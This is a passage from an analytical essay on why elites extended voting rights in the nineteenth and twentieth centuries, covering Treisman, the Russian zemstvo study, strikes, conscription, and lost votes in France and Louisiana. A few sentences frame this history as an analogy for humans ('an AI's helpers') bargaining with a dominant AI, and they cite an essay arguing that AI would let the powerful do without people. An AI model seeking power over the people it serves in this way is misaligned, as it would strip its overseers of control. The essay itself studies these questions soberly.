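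Treisman accepts that unrest was common, since popular mobilization came before democratization in 75 to 84 percent of cases. But it seldom worked in the way Acemoglu and Robinson describe. Often the ruler fell and someone else introduced democracy. Sometimes the protesters were angry about a lost war or a rigged election, and redistribution had little to do with it.

Calling a choice a mistake requires judging what would have happened otherwise, and Treisman made most of these judgments alone. A research assistant independently coded 14 cases and agreed on all 12 that Treisman had attributed to mistakes. This agreement is reassuring but covers only a twentieth of the total. The study also includes only cases that ended in democratization, so it can't show how often rulers make similar mistakes and stay in power.

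Mistakes and threats can also combine to bring about democracy. Louis-Philippe's refusal brought him down only because Parisians were ready to revolt. In the corrected version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, too, the elite sometimes refuse to extend the vote and face a revolution. But Treisman's evidence does undermine the idea that rulers usually saw the danger and made a calculated concession. If democracy often depended on rulers misjudging their position, the precedent is less reassuring for an AI's helpers, because they would have to hope that the AI made a serious mistake too.

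### Other reasons to extend the vote

A party may enfranchise people because it expects their votes. Before Britain's 1884 reform, according to Treisman, the Liberal politician Joseph Chamberlain believed that enfranchising rural householders would give his party a majority. Treisman counts that reform as a probable case of party competition, but also as a probable case of commitment under threat, because rural demonstrations had alarmed some members of Parliament. The 1867 reform is similarly hard to classify. Carlisle, in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, asks how a bill that aroused so little enthusiasm became law. Party rivalry is one possible answer, since politicians may pass a bill they dislike to stop their opponents from getting the credit. Fear of unrest is another, since a reform meeting in Hyde Park had turned into a major clash with the police.

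Lizzeri and Persico proposed that some elites extended the vote because they wanted better public services. A politician with 200 voters can win them over with jobs and favors, but with 200,000 voters, favors become too expensive, and clean water or paved streets win more votes for the same money. Members of the elite who are tired of paying for other people's favors may therefore want a larger electorate, even if nobody is threatening them. Treisman finds little sign of this motive around the world, but thinks early nineteenth-century Britain may be an exception.

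Ansell and Samuels emphasize the new economic groups that industrialization created. Manufacturers and merchants wanted the vote to protect their property from being taxed or seized by a government run by others. This motive explains better than fear of the poor why the 1832 reform favored property owners. It is less helpful in explaining later reforms, which gave the vote to workers with little property to protect.

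Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, connect this concern about the state with the riots. English property owners had long opposed professional police forces because they feared the king would control them. Cox and colleagues argue that taxpayers became willing to fund the police after the Whigs limited royal power by putting civil spending under Parliament's control and reforming elections. In 81 towns that set up forces in 1836, policing took up an average of 23 percent of the next year's spending.

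On this account, disorder did encourage reform, but the elite shared power with the middle class to get help controlling the poor. The order of events fits this explanation, although it doesn't prove that the Whigs already had the police in mind when they wrote the Reform Bill. Murkens, in *Unintended Democracy*, likewise describes the Reform Acts as anti-democratic measures that reformers passed to keep some of their privileges.

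People in power may also come to believe that excluding others is wrong. This is probably the hardest explanation to test, because politicians who give way under pressure may say they were persuaded, and a long campaign can both frighten people and change their minds.

### Votes for women

Women's suffrage is hard for the threat account to explain. In the model, elites extend the vote to prevent revolution, and this works as a promise of redistribution because the poor can then outvote the rich. But women belonged to rich and poor families alike, so giving them the vote would not necessarily have made the typical voter poorer.

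Treisman, like Acemoglu and Robinson, treats women's suffrage separately because different factors probably influenced it. The suffragettes' bombings are poor evidence that the threat of revolution won women the vote, because their campaign had no realistic prospect of overthrowing the state. If it counted as a revolutionary threat, so would almost any militant protest, and the theory would be little help in predicting when reform will happen.

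It seems better to limit the theory to votes for poorer men and accept that elites sometimes share power with people who can't overthrow them. Such cases are more encouraging for an AI's helpers than anything in the model. However, the men who voted for women's suffrage were sharing power with their own wives, daughters and colleagues, and it is unclear what would change an AI's attitude in a similar way.

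Unrest at home and revolution abroad seem to make reform more likely, but some reforms happened without a serious threat, and there is much less evidence that elites were trying to make a believable promise. The evidence also doesn't show whether frequent threats lead to less reform than rare ones. English voters may have turned to reform after one winter of riots, but we don't know how they would have responded to riots every winter.

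### Frequent unrest in imperial Russia

In 1864, Tsar Alexander II created the zemstvo, an elected local assembly that could raise taxes and spend them on services such as schools and health care. Dower and colleagues studied 365 districts that received one. The law gave each district a fixed number of seats for rural landowners, urban property owners and peasant communities. Peasants had about 41 percent of the seats on average, with a range of 15 to 69 percent across districts. Officials in St. Petersburg set all these numbers in one reform, so we can compare districts that had the same ruler at the same time but different histories of unrest.

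Dower and colleagues measured unrest using a Soviet-era chronicle of peasant disturbances. For each district, they calculated the share of years from 1851 to 1863 with at least one disturbance. On average, districts had disturbances in just under four of those thirteen years.

A district at the 75th percentile of unrest, meaning it was more turbulent than three-quarters of the districts, had about three more years of unrest than one at the 25th percentile. In a simple comparison, peasants' share of the seats was only about one percentage point lower in the more turbulent district.

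However, the chronicle almost certainly misses many disturbances, and some that it includes posed little danger to the nobility. Some districts are therefore wrongly counted as calm and others as turbulent. These errors make the two groups look more alike than they were, which can hide most of a real difference between them.

Dower and colleagues dealt with this by using two instruments, the first of which was serfdom. Serfs were peasants whom the law tied to a noble's estate, and they rebelled more than peasants on state land. The number of serfs in a district depended partly on which land the tsars had granted to nobles decades or centuries earlier. After accounting for distance from Moscow, soil, population and whether the district contained a provincial capital, Dower and colleagues treated the remaining variation as an accident of history. They then compared districts by how much unrest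 serfdom would lead us to expect.

Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of unrest now cuts the predicted peasant share of seats from 48.3 to 38.5 percent, a much larger difference than before. In an assembly that decided by simple majority, that drop takes peasants from nearly controlling the outcome to needing a good many allies.

The other instrument was religious polarization, which is highest when two faiths of equal size share a district and close to zero when nearly everyone has the same religion. The state relied on religious leaders to help keep order, and this worked less well where several faiths competed. With this instrument, the same increase in unrest implies a loss of about 7.6 percentage points. This estimate is much less precise, and the data do not rule out an effect close to zero.

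Using two instruments helps because they have different weaknesses. For example, officials might have thought former serfs unfit to govern and given them fewer seats even where they were peaceful. Dower and colleagues reply that the government saw peasants as a single group, and that the result barely changes when they allow for the number of rural schools. The objection also doesn't apply to religious polarization, which had almost no correlation with serfdom once they allowed for other differences between districts.

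Individual districts show the same pattern. In Solikamsk, which had a history of large peasant protests, the authorities gave landowning nobles more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them. Two districts in Kazan province had a similar number of eligible nobles but little unrest, and there the authorities let peasants dominate the assembly.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts all this, and most rival theories do not. But the data can't fully separate how often peasants rebelled from how much trouble they caused. This matters because, in the model, the frequency of a threat and its strength have opposite effects on the vote. Dower and colleagues get similar results when they replace the frequency of unrest with the total number of disturbances per person.

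### The missing payments

In the model, people who can often threaten the elite need fewer seats because the elite will keep paying them. Dower and colleagues tested this by comparing rural school openings between 1860 and 1880 in the 365 districts that had assemblies with those in 123 that did not.

According to the model, unrest should have had two opposing effects in districts with an assembly. It gave the authorities more reason to spend on peasants but left peasants with fewer seats from which to demand spending, so the effects should have roughly cancelled out. Districts without an assembly had no seats to lose, so more unrest should have brought them more schools.

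The opposite happened. In districts without an assembly, an extra year of unrest in every five was associated with about 0.18 fewer new schools per thousand rural residents, when the average district gained only 0.27. In districts with an assembly, the corresponding reduction was about 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

The authorities might have spent money on health care for peasants instead of schools. Dower and colleagues tried to allow for this by estimating total spending from the number of schools, and the contradiction remained. A more serious problem is that the government did not choose the districts without assemblies at random. Many were in the western borderlands, where Polish nobles held local power, and the government may have treated turbulent peasants there differently for other reasons. Even so, the test does not support the idea that regular payments took the place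 of seats.

Dower and colleagues consider several other explanations. The government may have been punishing rebellious peasants, but it left their share of seats unchanged until 1890 and then reduced it, so good behavior brought no reward. It may also have given landowners more seats to encourage them to keep order, since the central state paid most of the cost of sending in troops.

They think officials more likely feared that seats would help peasants organize. Unrest had increased after serfdom ended in 1861, and the minister in charge of the new assemblies wanted to keep "communists and men of low morality" out of them. This resembles Paine's argument that a ruler may refuse to share power when doing so would strengthen the opposition. It is also a less hopeful account of frequent threats than Acemoglu and Robinson's, since the most turbulent Russian districts seem to have received less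 money as well as less power.

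## How numbers, labor and military service gave ordinary people leverage

The most rebellious Russian peasants could do harm, but not enough to make concessions the better choice for the tsar's officials. To keep what it wins, a group also needs a recurring threat, which is an ability to harm or overthrow a ruler that returns after the group has used it or been bought off. At the tennis club, a member who knows an embarrassing secret about the founders loses power over them once the secret is out, while the volunteers can stop sweeping the courts this summer and again next summer.

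Ordinary people in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were in the same position as the volunteers. They were numerous, they did nearly all the work, and governments increasingly needed them to fight.

### Numbers

A crowd is dangerous only if its members act together. Suppose 1,000 people in a town would like to march on the governor's house, and the governor has enough soldiers to arrest 50. If 40 people turn up, they all go to jail. If 500 turn up, each has a one in ten chance of arrest, and the governor has lost control of the street. People who would all march with 500 others might all stay home if they expected only 40. The same people can therefore be harmless for years and then overwhelm the governor in an afternoon, once each expects the others to come.

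People form these expectations partly by watching their neighbors. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, studied the Swing riots in 9,674 parishes and found more unrest where people lived closer together. Parishes that had sent more men to fight Napoleon also seem to have had more riots, perhaps because former soldiers knew how to organize. This last finding is weak because Caprettini and Voth inferred military service from the ratio of men to women in 1801.

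Numbers also make a threat hard to remove. If the governor jails 50 of the 1,000, the other 950 can still march, and they may be angrier. Jailing or killing everyone would end the threat but leave nobody to grow food, pay taxes or serve in the army. Rulers who need their people therefore tend to punish a few to frighten the rest. After more than 3,000 Swing riots, for example, a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

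Punishing a few people works better when they are the ones who coordinate the rest. In *Carbon democracy*, Mitchell (2009) describes a 1953 strike against Aramco, the American company that controlled Saudi Arabia's oil. After ten days, the workers had been promised reforms, and the oilfields were under martial law. The reforms didn't come, and despite martial law the workers organized more stoppages and then a general strike in July 1956. By then they were demanding a constitution and the right to form political parties. Aramco's security department identified the leaders to the Saudi security forces, who imprisoned or deported them. Most of the workers remained, but they did not get a constitution.

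### Striking for the vote

Soldiers can disperse a crowd, but they can't easily run a coal mine or a railway. Strikers do harm by withholding their labor, and the employer needs that labor as much as before when they return. They can therefore strike again, as long as they can afford to go without wages.

Belgian workers used this power to demand the vote. In April 1893, after parliament rejected votes for all men, some 200,000 people stopped work for about a week. Parliament then gave every man over 25 a vote, which made the electorate roughly ten times as large. But it also gave second and third votes to men with property or education, so workers gained less power than equal votes would have given them. Coal miners led another strike in 1902, according to Mitchell's *Carbon Democracy* (2011), but it ended without a reform. Belgian men did not get equal votes until 1919.

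Finland's general strike of 1905 also lasted about a week, but it achieved much more. Finland was then part of the Russian Empire. The strike stopped Finland's trains and closed factories, shops and schools. The tsar agreed to a new parliament, and in 1906 Finnish women and men gained the vote on equal terms. By 1910, 45 percent of Finland's population could vote, compared with 22 percent in Belgium and 18 percent in Britain, according to *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008).

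The Finns went on strike in a very favorable week, whether by choice or by luck. Russia had just lost a war against Japan, and strikes were paralyzing the rest of the empire, so the tsar had few troops to spare. The Belgian government faced no such emergency in 1902. A strike's force seems to depend a good deal on the ruler's other problems, which the strikers don't control.

Friedrich Engels dismissed the general strike in 1873. He argued that workers lacked the money and organization for one, and that if they ever acquired them, they would be strong enough to overthrow the state and wouldn't need to strike. The Belgian strike of 1893 is a counterexample, since the workers were strong enough to win a reform but not to take over the country. Mitchell attributes that strength more to where some of them worked than to how many there were.

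### Coal miners and the position they held

Before coal, people got most of their energy from wood, crops, animals, wind and water. These were spread across the countryside, so no small group could cut them off. By 1900, factories, trains and power stations in the industrial countries depended on coal that came from a few regions and traveled along a few railways and canals. Miners, railway workers and dockers could leave distant cities without fuel by stopping work.

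Miners were also hard to supervise. Usually two men worked alone in an underground chamber and decided for themselves where to cut. Mitchell thinks their militancy came partly from defending this independence. American coal miners struck at about three times the average rate for major industries between 1881 and 1905.

A wave of German coal strikes in 1889 shocked Kaiser Wilhelm II into supporting labor reforms. He called an international conference on working conditions, and on the day it opened in March 1890, miners in England and Wales began a strike that involved 260,000 people, according to the *New York Times*.

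Mitchell supports the point about position with examples of coal workers elsewhere. Miners at Zonguldak, on Turkey's Black Sea coast, struck repeatedly, and coal loaders struck in 1882 at Port Said in Egypt, then the world's largest coaling station. But their coal did not feed large industries in their own countries, so they could not bring those countries to a halt, and their strikes had much less political force. The comparison is suggestive, but Turkey and Egypt differed from Britain and Germany in many other ways that could also explain the result.

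Rulers can respond to this kind of leverage by changing the supply chain. After the Second World War, American planners helped western Europe switch from coal to oil. They sent scarce steel to build a pipeline from Saudi Arabia to the Mediterranean, partly to weaken Europe's coal miners. Oil comes up under its own pressure, so it needs fewer workers, and they stay above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipes replace railway crews. If a strike closes one oilfield, the company can send its tankers to another.

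Oil workers still had some power. In 1948, strikers in Iraq closed a pumping station called K3, which supplied gasoline to other stations on the pipeline, and kept it closed for two weeks. The company then surrounded them with machine guns and armored cars and cut off their food. The strikers set out to march 250 kilometers to Baghdad, but the police trapped them at Fallujah, imprisoned the leaders and sent the others back to work. K3 was so important that a small group could do great damage by closing it, but a small group in one place is also easy to surround.

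Mitchell argues that the threat to coal supplies helped push industrialists and politicians into accepting universal suffrage and the welfare state. The timing fits the reforms around the First World War better than the earlier ones. Britain had already extended the vote three times before its miners, railway workers and transport workers held their national strikes of 1911 and 1912. The Kaiser's reforms in 1890 concerned working conditions, so they are another case of a German ruler giving workers benefits instead of power. Mitchell's account explains well why rulers had to take miners seriously, but it explains less well why miners got the vote rather than some other concession.

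### Paying soldiers with the vote

Reluctant conscripts make a weak army. A conscript can hide in a ditch or surrender at the first chance, and unlike a rioter, he doesn't need to know what anyone else is doing. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the elite need conscripts to fight hard but can't fully observe whether they do. The elite can promise them money or the vote. If the conscripts don't fight, the country loses the war and the elite lose part of their income forever.

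Once the war is over, the promise of money has the usual commitment problem. Suppose that keeping the promise costs the elite 1 a year, that cheated soldiers would refuse to fight in the next war, and that the resulting defeat would cost the elite 20. Just after a war, the chance of another might be 10 percent a year. Breaking the promise would then cost the elite an expected 2 a year, so they keep paying. After a long peace, the chance might fall to 2 percent. The expected cost would then be only 0.4 a year, so the elite stop paying.

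The soldiers can foresee this, so they may refuse to fight for money alone. The vote is a better offer because the elite would grant it soon after the war, while they still fear the next one. In the model, the new voters can set taxes themselves during the peaceful years that follow.

Ticchi and Vindigni conclude that the elite are most likely to extend the vote when losing a war would do them moderate harm. If defeat would do them little harm, they offer the soldiers nothing. If it would ruin them, even a small chance of another war is enough to keep them paying the soldiers, who can therefore accept money instead of the vote. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people whom the elite urgently and constantly need may get benefits without power.

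Britain's reform of 1918 raised the number of voters from 8 million to 21 million. It fits the idea that states granted rights in return for service, but not the details of the model, which rules out reform during a war, because Parliament passed the act in February 1918, nine months before the fighting stopped. In Germany, the Kaiser promised at Easter 1917 to reform Prussia's unequal voting system after the war. Germany lost and a revolution removed him, so nobody found out whether he would have kept his promise after a victory.

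Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, looked for the same pattern across many countries since the Napoleonic Wars. They studied 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, and 47 extensions of male suffrage. These are the estimated chances of an extension in a given year:

| How the country recruited soldiers | At peace | At war |
|---|---|---|
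| Mainly by conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |
| Mainly by other means | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |

The difference is large, although only a few of the 47 extensions can have happened in countries fighting wars with conscript armies. Ingesson and colleagues also found that conscription did not make votes for women more likely, which is reassuring because almost no country conscripted women.

Ingesson and colleagues concluded that governments gave conscripts the vote as a reward for their service. They found no evidence that governments did so out of fear, even though conscription gathers and arms many young men. If fear had been the reason, broader democratic reforms should have come just after wars, when the soldiers returned home, and they did not. Conscripts still needed leverage to get their reward, because a government that has already received the service needs a reason to reward it. The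 possibility of another war provides that reason.

### How railways and missiles changed the size of armies

Governments did not always need millions of soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) collects figures on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army took most of its food from the land it marched through, so an army of millions was impossible to feed. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put.

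France first made major use of railways in a war in 1859. After that year, the great powers' wartime armies were on average about 2 million men larger than before. The share of the population under arms rose by about two percentage points, to more than double its typical eighteenth-century level. Onorato and colleagues found no comparable jump after the French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army. Most of the great powers that adopted universal conscription did so after railways spread, including Austria in 1868 and Russia in 1874.

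Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments that expected a war tended to take over existing railways but usually didn't lay more track. This makes it more likely that the railways came first and the large armies followed, rather than that military plans led countries to build railways.

Later technology had the opposite effect, because missiles and guided bombs that could hit distant targets accurately made huge armies less useful. After 1970, the share of people under arms in wartime fell back to roughly what it had been before 1859, though this estimate is less certain because the great powers fought few wars in those years. The United States ended its draft in 1973. Great powers had needed millions of soldiers for a little over a century, and that need ended for reasons unrelated to what the soldiers wanted.

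### Conscripts who got no vote

Prussia required military service of nearly all its men long before most of its rivals did. A law of 1814 obliged them to spend five years in the army, two of them in the reserve, and another fourteen in the militia. For more than thirty years afterward, they had no national parliament to vote for. The government had freed the serfs in 1807 and allowed some elections in towns, but it kept national power for itself. Japan made conscription universal in 1873 but did not give all men the vote until 1925.

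Ticchi and Vindigni explain the Prussian case by the country's exposed position in the middle of Europe, arguing that defeat would have been so damaging that the government's promises of social reform were believable. This is possible, but they had no direct measure of how damaging each country expected defeat to be. They infer largely from geography that Prussia was in great danger and Britain in moderate danger, and it would be easy to adjust such a judgment to fit the outcome.

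Germany in 1871 is also a difficult case for this research. Ingesson and colleagues use it as an example of conscription leading to the vote, because German men gained the vote just after a war. Ticchi and Vindigni use it as an example of conscripts receiving welfare without democracy. Both descriptions are accurate, because men could vote but the parliament they elected was weak. This suggests that a government can reward its soldiers with a vote that doesn't decide very much.

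Governments could also motivate soldiers without sharing power. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) reproduces an abstract in which Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that elites who needed mass armies provided more public services, took less for themselves and tried to make their people feel like one nation. A soldier who believes he is defending his own nation may fight hard without asking for a vote.

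### The threshers who revolted anyway

The groups described so far had leverage because they were needed. The Swing riots are harder to explain this way, because farmers were learning to do without the laborers who rioted. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income. Horse-powered machines let each worker thresh about five times as much, and water-powered ones about ten times as much. The laborers had less and less winter work to withhold, yet they produced the largest wave of unrest in English history.

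Caprettini and Voth located threshing machines using old newspaper advertisements and farming surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a threshing machine and 13.6 percent of those without one. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected unrest, so Caprettini and Voth used soil type as an instrument for machine adoption. Early machines were worth using only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in the 1830s, but they had not been more violent before the machines spread.

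The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Each extra machine goes with about 0.4 more riots in the simple comparison, but with more than 6 in the estimate that uses soil. Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the gap to missing records. That is believable, since advertisements mentioned machines in only 11 percent of the parishes where rioters are known to have attacked them. Even so, 6 extra riots per machine is a lot when the average parish had 0.3 riots.

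Losing their winter work gave the laborers a reason to revolt, and they were still able to do it. Haystacks and barns stood in open country where nobody could guard them all, and in the second half of 1830 rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, probably because laborers there could leave for other jobs.

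The laborers were not entirely replaceable, however. The machines raised unemployment in winter but not in summer, when farmers still needed people for the harvest. Landowners also relied on human soldiers to put down the riots. The case is therefore good evidence that people can revolt after losing part of their economic value, but much weaker evidence about people who have lost all of it.

It is also unclear how much the rioters gained. They did not get the vote in 1832, even if their riots helped others to get it. An earlier version of the study, Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), reported that the adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. If so, the laborers delayed their own replacement by machines, which may have been worth more to them than a vote. This finding deserves some caution, because the summary of the published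 article omits it.

### Four conditions for lasting leverage

Being numerous, useful or armed gave people lasting leverage only under certain conditions, and a group that does not meet all of them is vulnerable.

1. **The group can impose a cost on the ruler.** Hard or important work is not enough. The coal loaders at Port Said did the same kind of work as those in British ports, but stopping it did not shut down Egypt's industry.

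2. **The cost is greater than the cost of the concession.** A lasting concession has to be weighed against all the harm it prevents. If a strike costs the ruler 10 and is likely every five years, it costs 2 a year on average. The ruler gains by granting something that costs 1 a year, but would rather put up with the strikes than grant something that costs 3.

3. **The ability survives being used.** The Belgian workers who won a reform in 1893 were able to strike again in 1902, even though they lost. The Saudi oil workers had much less left after 1956, because their strike had shown the company whom to remove.

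4. **The ruler cannot cheaply replace or seize what the group holds.** In 1889, employers in Glasgow broke a dock strike by hiring unskilled men. The dockers came back and worked as slowly and clumsily as their replacements had. After three days the employers raised their wages. They had been able to get the dockers back to the docks, but not to make them work well, and the substitutes were no better. With good substitutes, they could have sent the dockers home.

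## What keeps a right in force after the threat has faded

The Glasgow employers could have cut the dockers' wages again once they found good substitutes. The right to vote seems safer than a wage because people who have it can vote against anyone who tries to take it away, but people with enough force can still change the rule that grants it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the vote is permanent. Without that assumption, the poor have to consider how long the vote will last before they accept it.

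### A vote that the elite can abolish

In the earlier example, a poor person gets 0.4 per period without the vote and 0.7 with it. A permanent vote is worth 7 in total and a revolt 6, so the poor accept the vote. Now suppose that once they accept, revolt will never be feasible again, and that in each later period the elite abolish the vote for good with probability *p*.

A poor person gets 0.7 in the first period. In the next, the vote either survives and is worth as much as before, or disappears and leaves the poor person with 4, the value of never having had it. If *V* is the value of the vote, then:

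*V* = 0.7 + 0.9 × [(1 − *p*)*V* + 4*p*]

Solving for *V* gives (0.7 + 3.6*p*) / (0.1 + 0.9*p*), which falls below 6 once *p* exceeds about 5.6 percent. At that rate the vote would last 18 periods on average, so the poor would turn down even a vote they expected to keep for a long time. They would do so because a revolt would give them 0.6 in every period, whereas the vote gives them only 0.1 more while it lasts and 0.2 less after they lose it.

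The poor can tolerate a higher risk if revolt may become feasible again, because the elite might then have to give the vote back. The last column of the table assumes that revolt is feasible in one period in five and that each new threat restores the vote.

| Chance of abolition per period | Value of the vote if the threat never returns | Value if a returning threat restores the vote |
|---|---|---|
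| 0% | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 2% | 6.54 | 6.85 |
| 5% | 6.07 | 6.66 |
| 10% | 5.58 | 6.39 |
| 20% | 5.07 | 5.98 |
| 100% | 4.30 | 4.84 |

With a returning threat, the vote remains worth at least 6 until *p* reaches about 19 percent, more than three times the earlier limit.

The example treats *p* as fixed, but in practice it depends on what the elite would gain by abolishing the vote and who would try to stop them.

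### Votes that people lost

In France, all men gained the vote after the revolution of February 1848, but they kept it for little more than two years. In June 1848, the army crushed a second uprising by Paris workers and killed or arrested thousands of them. The workers had become much less dangerous, but they could still vote, and in the spring of 1850 Paris elected several left-wing candidates. Within weeks, a conservative assembly required voters to prove three years' residence in one place. This excluded many workers who moved to find jobs, and 2.8 million men lost the vote.

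They got the vote back eighteen months later, on the day the president, Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, seized power with the army's help. He restored it because he wanted a mass vote to approve his rule. The parliament that Frenchmen elected afterward had little power, so the vote had lost most of its value.

Black men in most of the former Confederacy gained the vote in 1867, when Congress put those states under military rule. Their right depended on federal force from the start, because most white southerners opposed it and many were armed. In 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to protect Louisiana's Republican government, and in 1891 the Senate set aside a bill for federal supervision of elections.

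Louisiana's 1898 constitution required voters to pass a literacy test or own property, unless they, their fathers or their grandfathers could vote at the start of 1867, when almost no Black Louisianan could. As a result, the number of registered Black voters fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904, according to the historian C. Vann Woodward's *The Strange Career of Jim Crow* (1955).

The Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race, stayed in the US Constitution throughout, but it did little for Black Louisianans once nobody strong enough to enforce it was willing to. Still, 21 years passed between the end of military protection and Louisiana's new constitution in 1898. Fraud and violence had made many Black votes worthless long before then, so the registration figures overstate how well the right survived. But the delay suggests that a right can outlast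 its protectors for a while.

Black southerners also had some of the usual sources of leverage. They made up about half of Louisiana's population and did much of its farm work. Landowners needed this labor, but that was not enough to protect Black voting rights, because debt and the threat of violence kept many families on the land even without the vote.

The loss of federal protection is probably only part of the explanation. The absence of federal troops gave Southern Democrats the opportunity to restrict voting, and in the 1890s they also had a motive, because they feared that poor white and Black farmers would vote together against them. The new rules took the vote from many poor white men too.

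### What abolition costs the elite

Britain never reversed its reforms. Argentina gave all men an effective vote in 1912 but had coups against elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Acemoglu and Robinson wrote their companion article on political transitions partly to explain this difference.

In their model, a coup ends democratic taxation, but the turmoil destroys part of everyone's income in that period. The elite compare this one-time loss with the taxes they would save afterward. They are most tempted in a recession, when there is less income to destroy. The coups in Brazil in 1964, Chile in 1973 and Argentina in 1976 all came during economic difficulties.

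If the elite would lose enough by attempting a coup, they never attempt one, and the poor can set whatever taxes they like. If the elite would lose less, the poor may have to lower taxes in every recession to keep them from acting. If the elite would lose less still, even a tax of zero won't prevent a coup, because they know the poor will raise taxes again when the recession ends. Here the poor have the commitment problem. They would like to promise permanently low taxes, but nobody would believe them. The country then alternates between democracy and elite rule, and the poor tax as heavily as they can while they have the chance.

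Greater inequality makes a coup more attractive to the elite, because poor voters choose higher taxes when there is more to redistribute. Land reform or better schools could make democracy safer in the long run by reducing the poor's need for redistribution. But an elite that sees such a reform coming has a reason to stage a coup before it takes effect. Acemoglu and Robinson give the 1954 coup in Guatemala as an example, along with those in Brazil and Chile.

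In the running example, a rich person gets roughly 2.2 per period under democracy and 3.4 without it. If revolt will never be feasible again, abolishing the vote gains that person 1.2 in every period, or 12 in total. Abolition is then worthwhile unless it costs more than 12, about three and a half periods of untaxed income. If revolt is feasible in one period out of five and restores the vote each time, the gain is only about 4.3. A threat that may return protects the vote even in quiet periods, because the elite wouldn't keep their gains for long.

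The model takes the cost of a coup as given, but the source of that cost matters. Some of it is ordinary disruption, such as closed banks and canceled orders. Much of the rest probably comes from people who strike, riot or refuse to pay taxes. If nobody could do any of these things, a coup would be less costly, and a right to vote that had looked secure might no longer be.

### How elections help people resist

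Elections may make resistance easier to organize. Suppose 1,000 people in a town would march on the governor's house if they expected enough others to come. If the governor raises taxes slightly every year, nobody knows which increase will bring the neighbors out. If he cancels an election, everyone finds out at once and knows that everyone else has too.

Paine describes a group of theories, including Barry Weingast's and James Fearon's accounts of elections, in which people use formal rules to recognize which acts are out of bounds, so they can act together against a ruler who commits one. This could explain why an old right seems to need no force behind it. A governor who expects people to march if he cancels an election won't cancel it, so the threat is never carried out.

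A clever ruler can avoid giving such a clear signal. The French law of 1850 didn't mention workers, only residence, and Louisiana's constitution mentioned literacy, property and grandfathers but not race. Most people understood what these rules were for, but each one gave supporters something else to argue about. Even a clear signal is useful only to people who can act on it. If the governor has enough soldiers to arrest all 1,000 marchers, he can cancel the election openly.

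Political parties can also defend a right. Politicians who owe their seats to new voters will be out of office if those voters lose the vote, and a party has offices, newspapers and lists of supporters that help it organize protests. But a party has less reason to defend voters it can win without. Most Black southerners voted Republican, but the party won the presidency in 1880, and several more times before 1910, without carrying a single former Confederate state.

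People may also get used to a right. Someone who has voted for forty years may find abolishing the vote unthinkable, and so may the officials who run the elections. This is plausible but hard to test, because many of the countries where people have voted longest are also rich. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that rich countries have milder recessions, which would make coups less attractive there regardless of habit.

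Finally, a ruler who abolishes the vote needs people to turn voters away and arrest the ones who object. The personal essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that this dependence limits how far the powerful can go, because the police can stand aside while protesters bring down a government, and soldiers can mutiny. But in the examples above, Chile's army carried out the 1973 coup itself, and Louisiana found enough registrars to apply its new rules. Police and soldiers seem to restrain a ruler mainly when they sympathize with the people they would have to suppress. The essay adds that AI would weaken even this restraint by making the powerful less dependent on other people.

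### Why rulers may refuse to make a right secure

If people keep rights because they can defend them, they should ask for the means of defense along with the right. Rulers have sometimes granted both. Medieval European kings were short of coin, so they rewarded supporters with land, which gave nobles wealth and soldiers that the kings didn't control. According to Paine, France's kings were weaker than some of their own dukes for centuries. Many civil wars end with an agreement to take rebels into the national army. The rebels don't completely disarm, so they can fight again if the government breaks its word.

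A ruler who grants this kind of protection also makes it easier for the other side to overthrow him. Paine notes that in Africa, ethnic groups with posts in the central government launch coups more often than groups without them, and succeed more often. Many leaders therefore run the defense ministry themselves or give it to a member of their own party.

In Paine's model, sharing power guarantees the opposition an income and improves its chance of winning a revolt. An opposition with a secure income accepts smaller payments when revolt is feasible, and this saving exactly offsets what the guarantee costs the ruler. The ruler loses only because the opposition is now more likely to win a revolt, and must receive as much in peace as it could expect from fighting.

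This is why the ruler in the earlier example would share power if doing so raised the opposition's chance of victory to 90 percent, but would fight if sharing power made the opposition certain to win. Both sides would do better with a peaceful split that gave the opposition a little less, but the opposition can't credibly promise not to use its new strength, so it has a commitment problem too.

Paine also considers a ruler who sometimes gets the chance to break a power-sharing deal, for example by shutting down parliament or canceling elections. Paine assumes that such chances are rarer when the opposition is stronger. Strength can therefore make a deal worth accepting for the opposition, but it can also tempt the opposition to revolt.

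The revocable vote illustrates both effects. With a 10 percent chance of abolition and no returning threat, the vote is worth 5.58 to the poor, who would rather revolt because revolt is worth 6. If the reform also gave them enough force to cut that chance to 4 percent, the vote would be worth 6.21 and they would accept it. But the same force might also help them seize more of the country's wealth intact. If that raised the value of revolt to 6.5, they would refuse the vote unless the chance of abolition fell to about 2 percent.

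### How much force has to be on each side

Models in which a temporary threat wins lasting rights usually assume that institutions are strong enough to stop a ruler from regaining power. Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, asks where this strength could come from. In Luo's model, no court or constitution can bind anyone, and a ruler's power is the chance of defeating the opposition in a fight.

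In quiet periods, the ruler sometimes has a chance to gain power, up to a limit set by things like geography and military technology. The opposition can foresee this and may decide to fight before the ruler becomes too strong. A deal holds if the opposition will fight once the ruler's power passes an agreed level, and if the ruler would rather stay below that level than fight. For example, a king might keep 5,000 soldiers because he knows the nobles will revolt if he recruits more.

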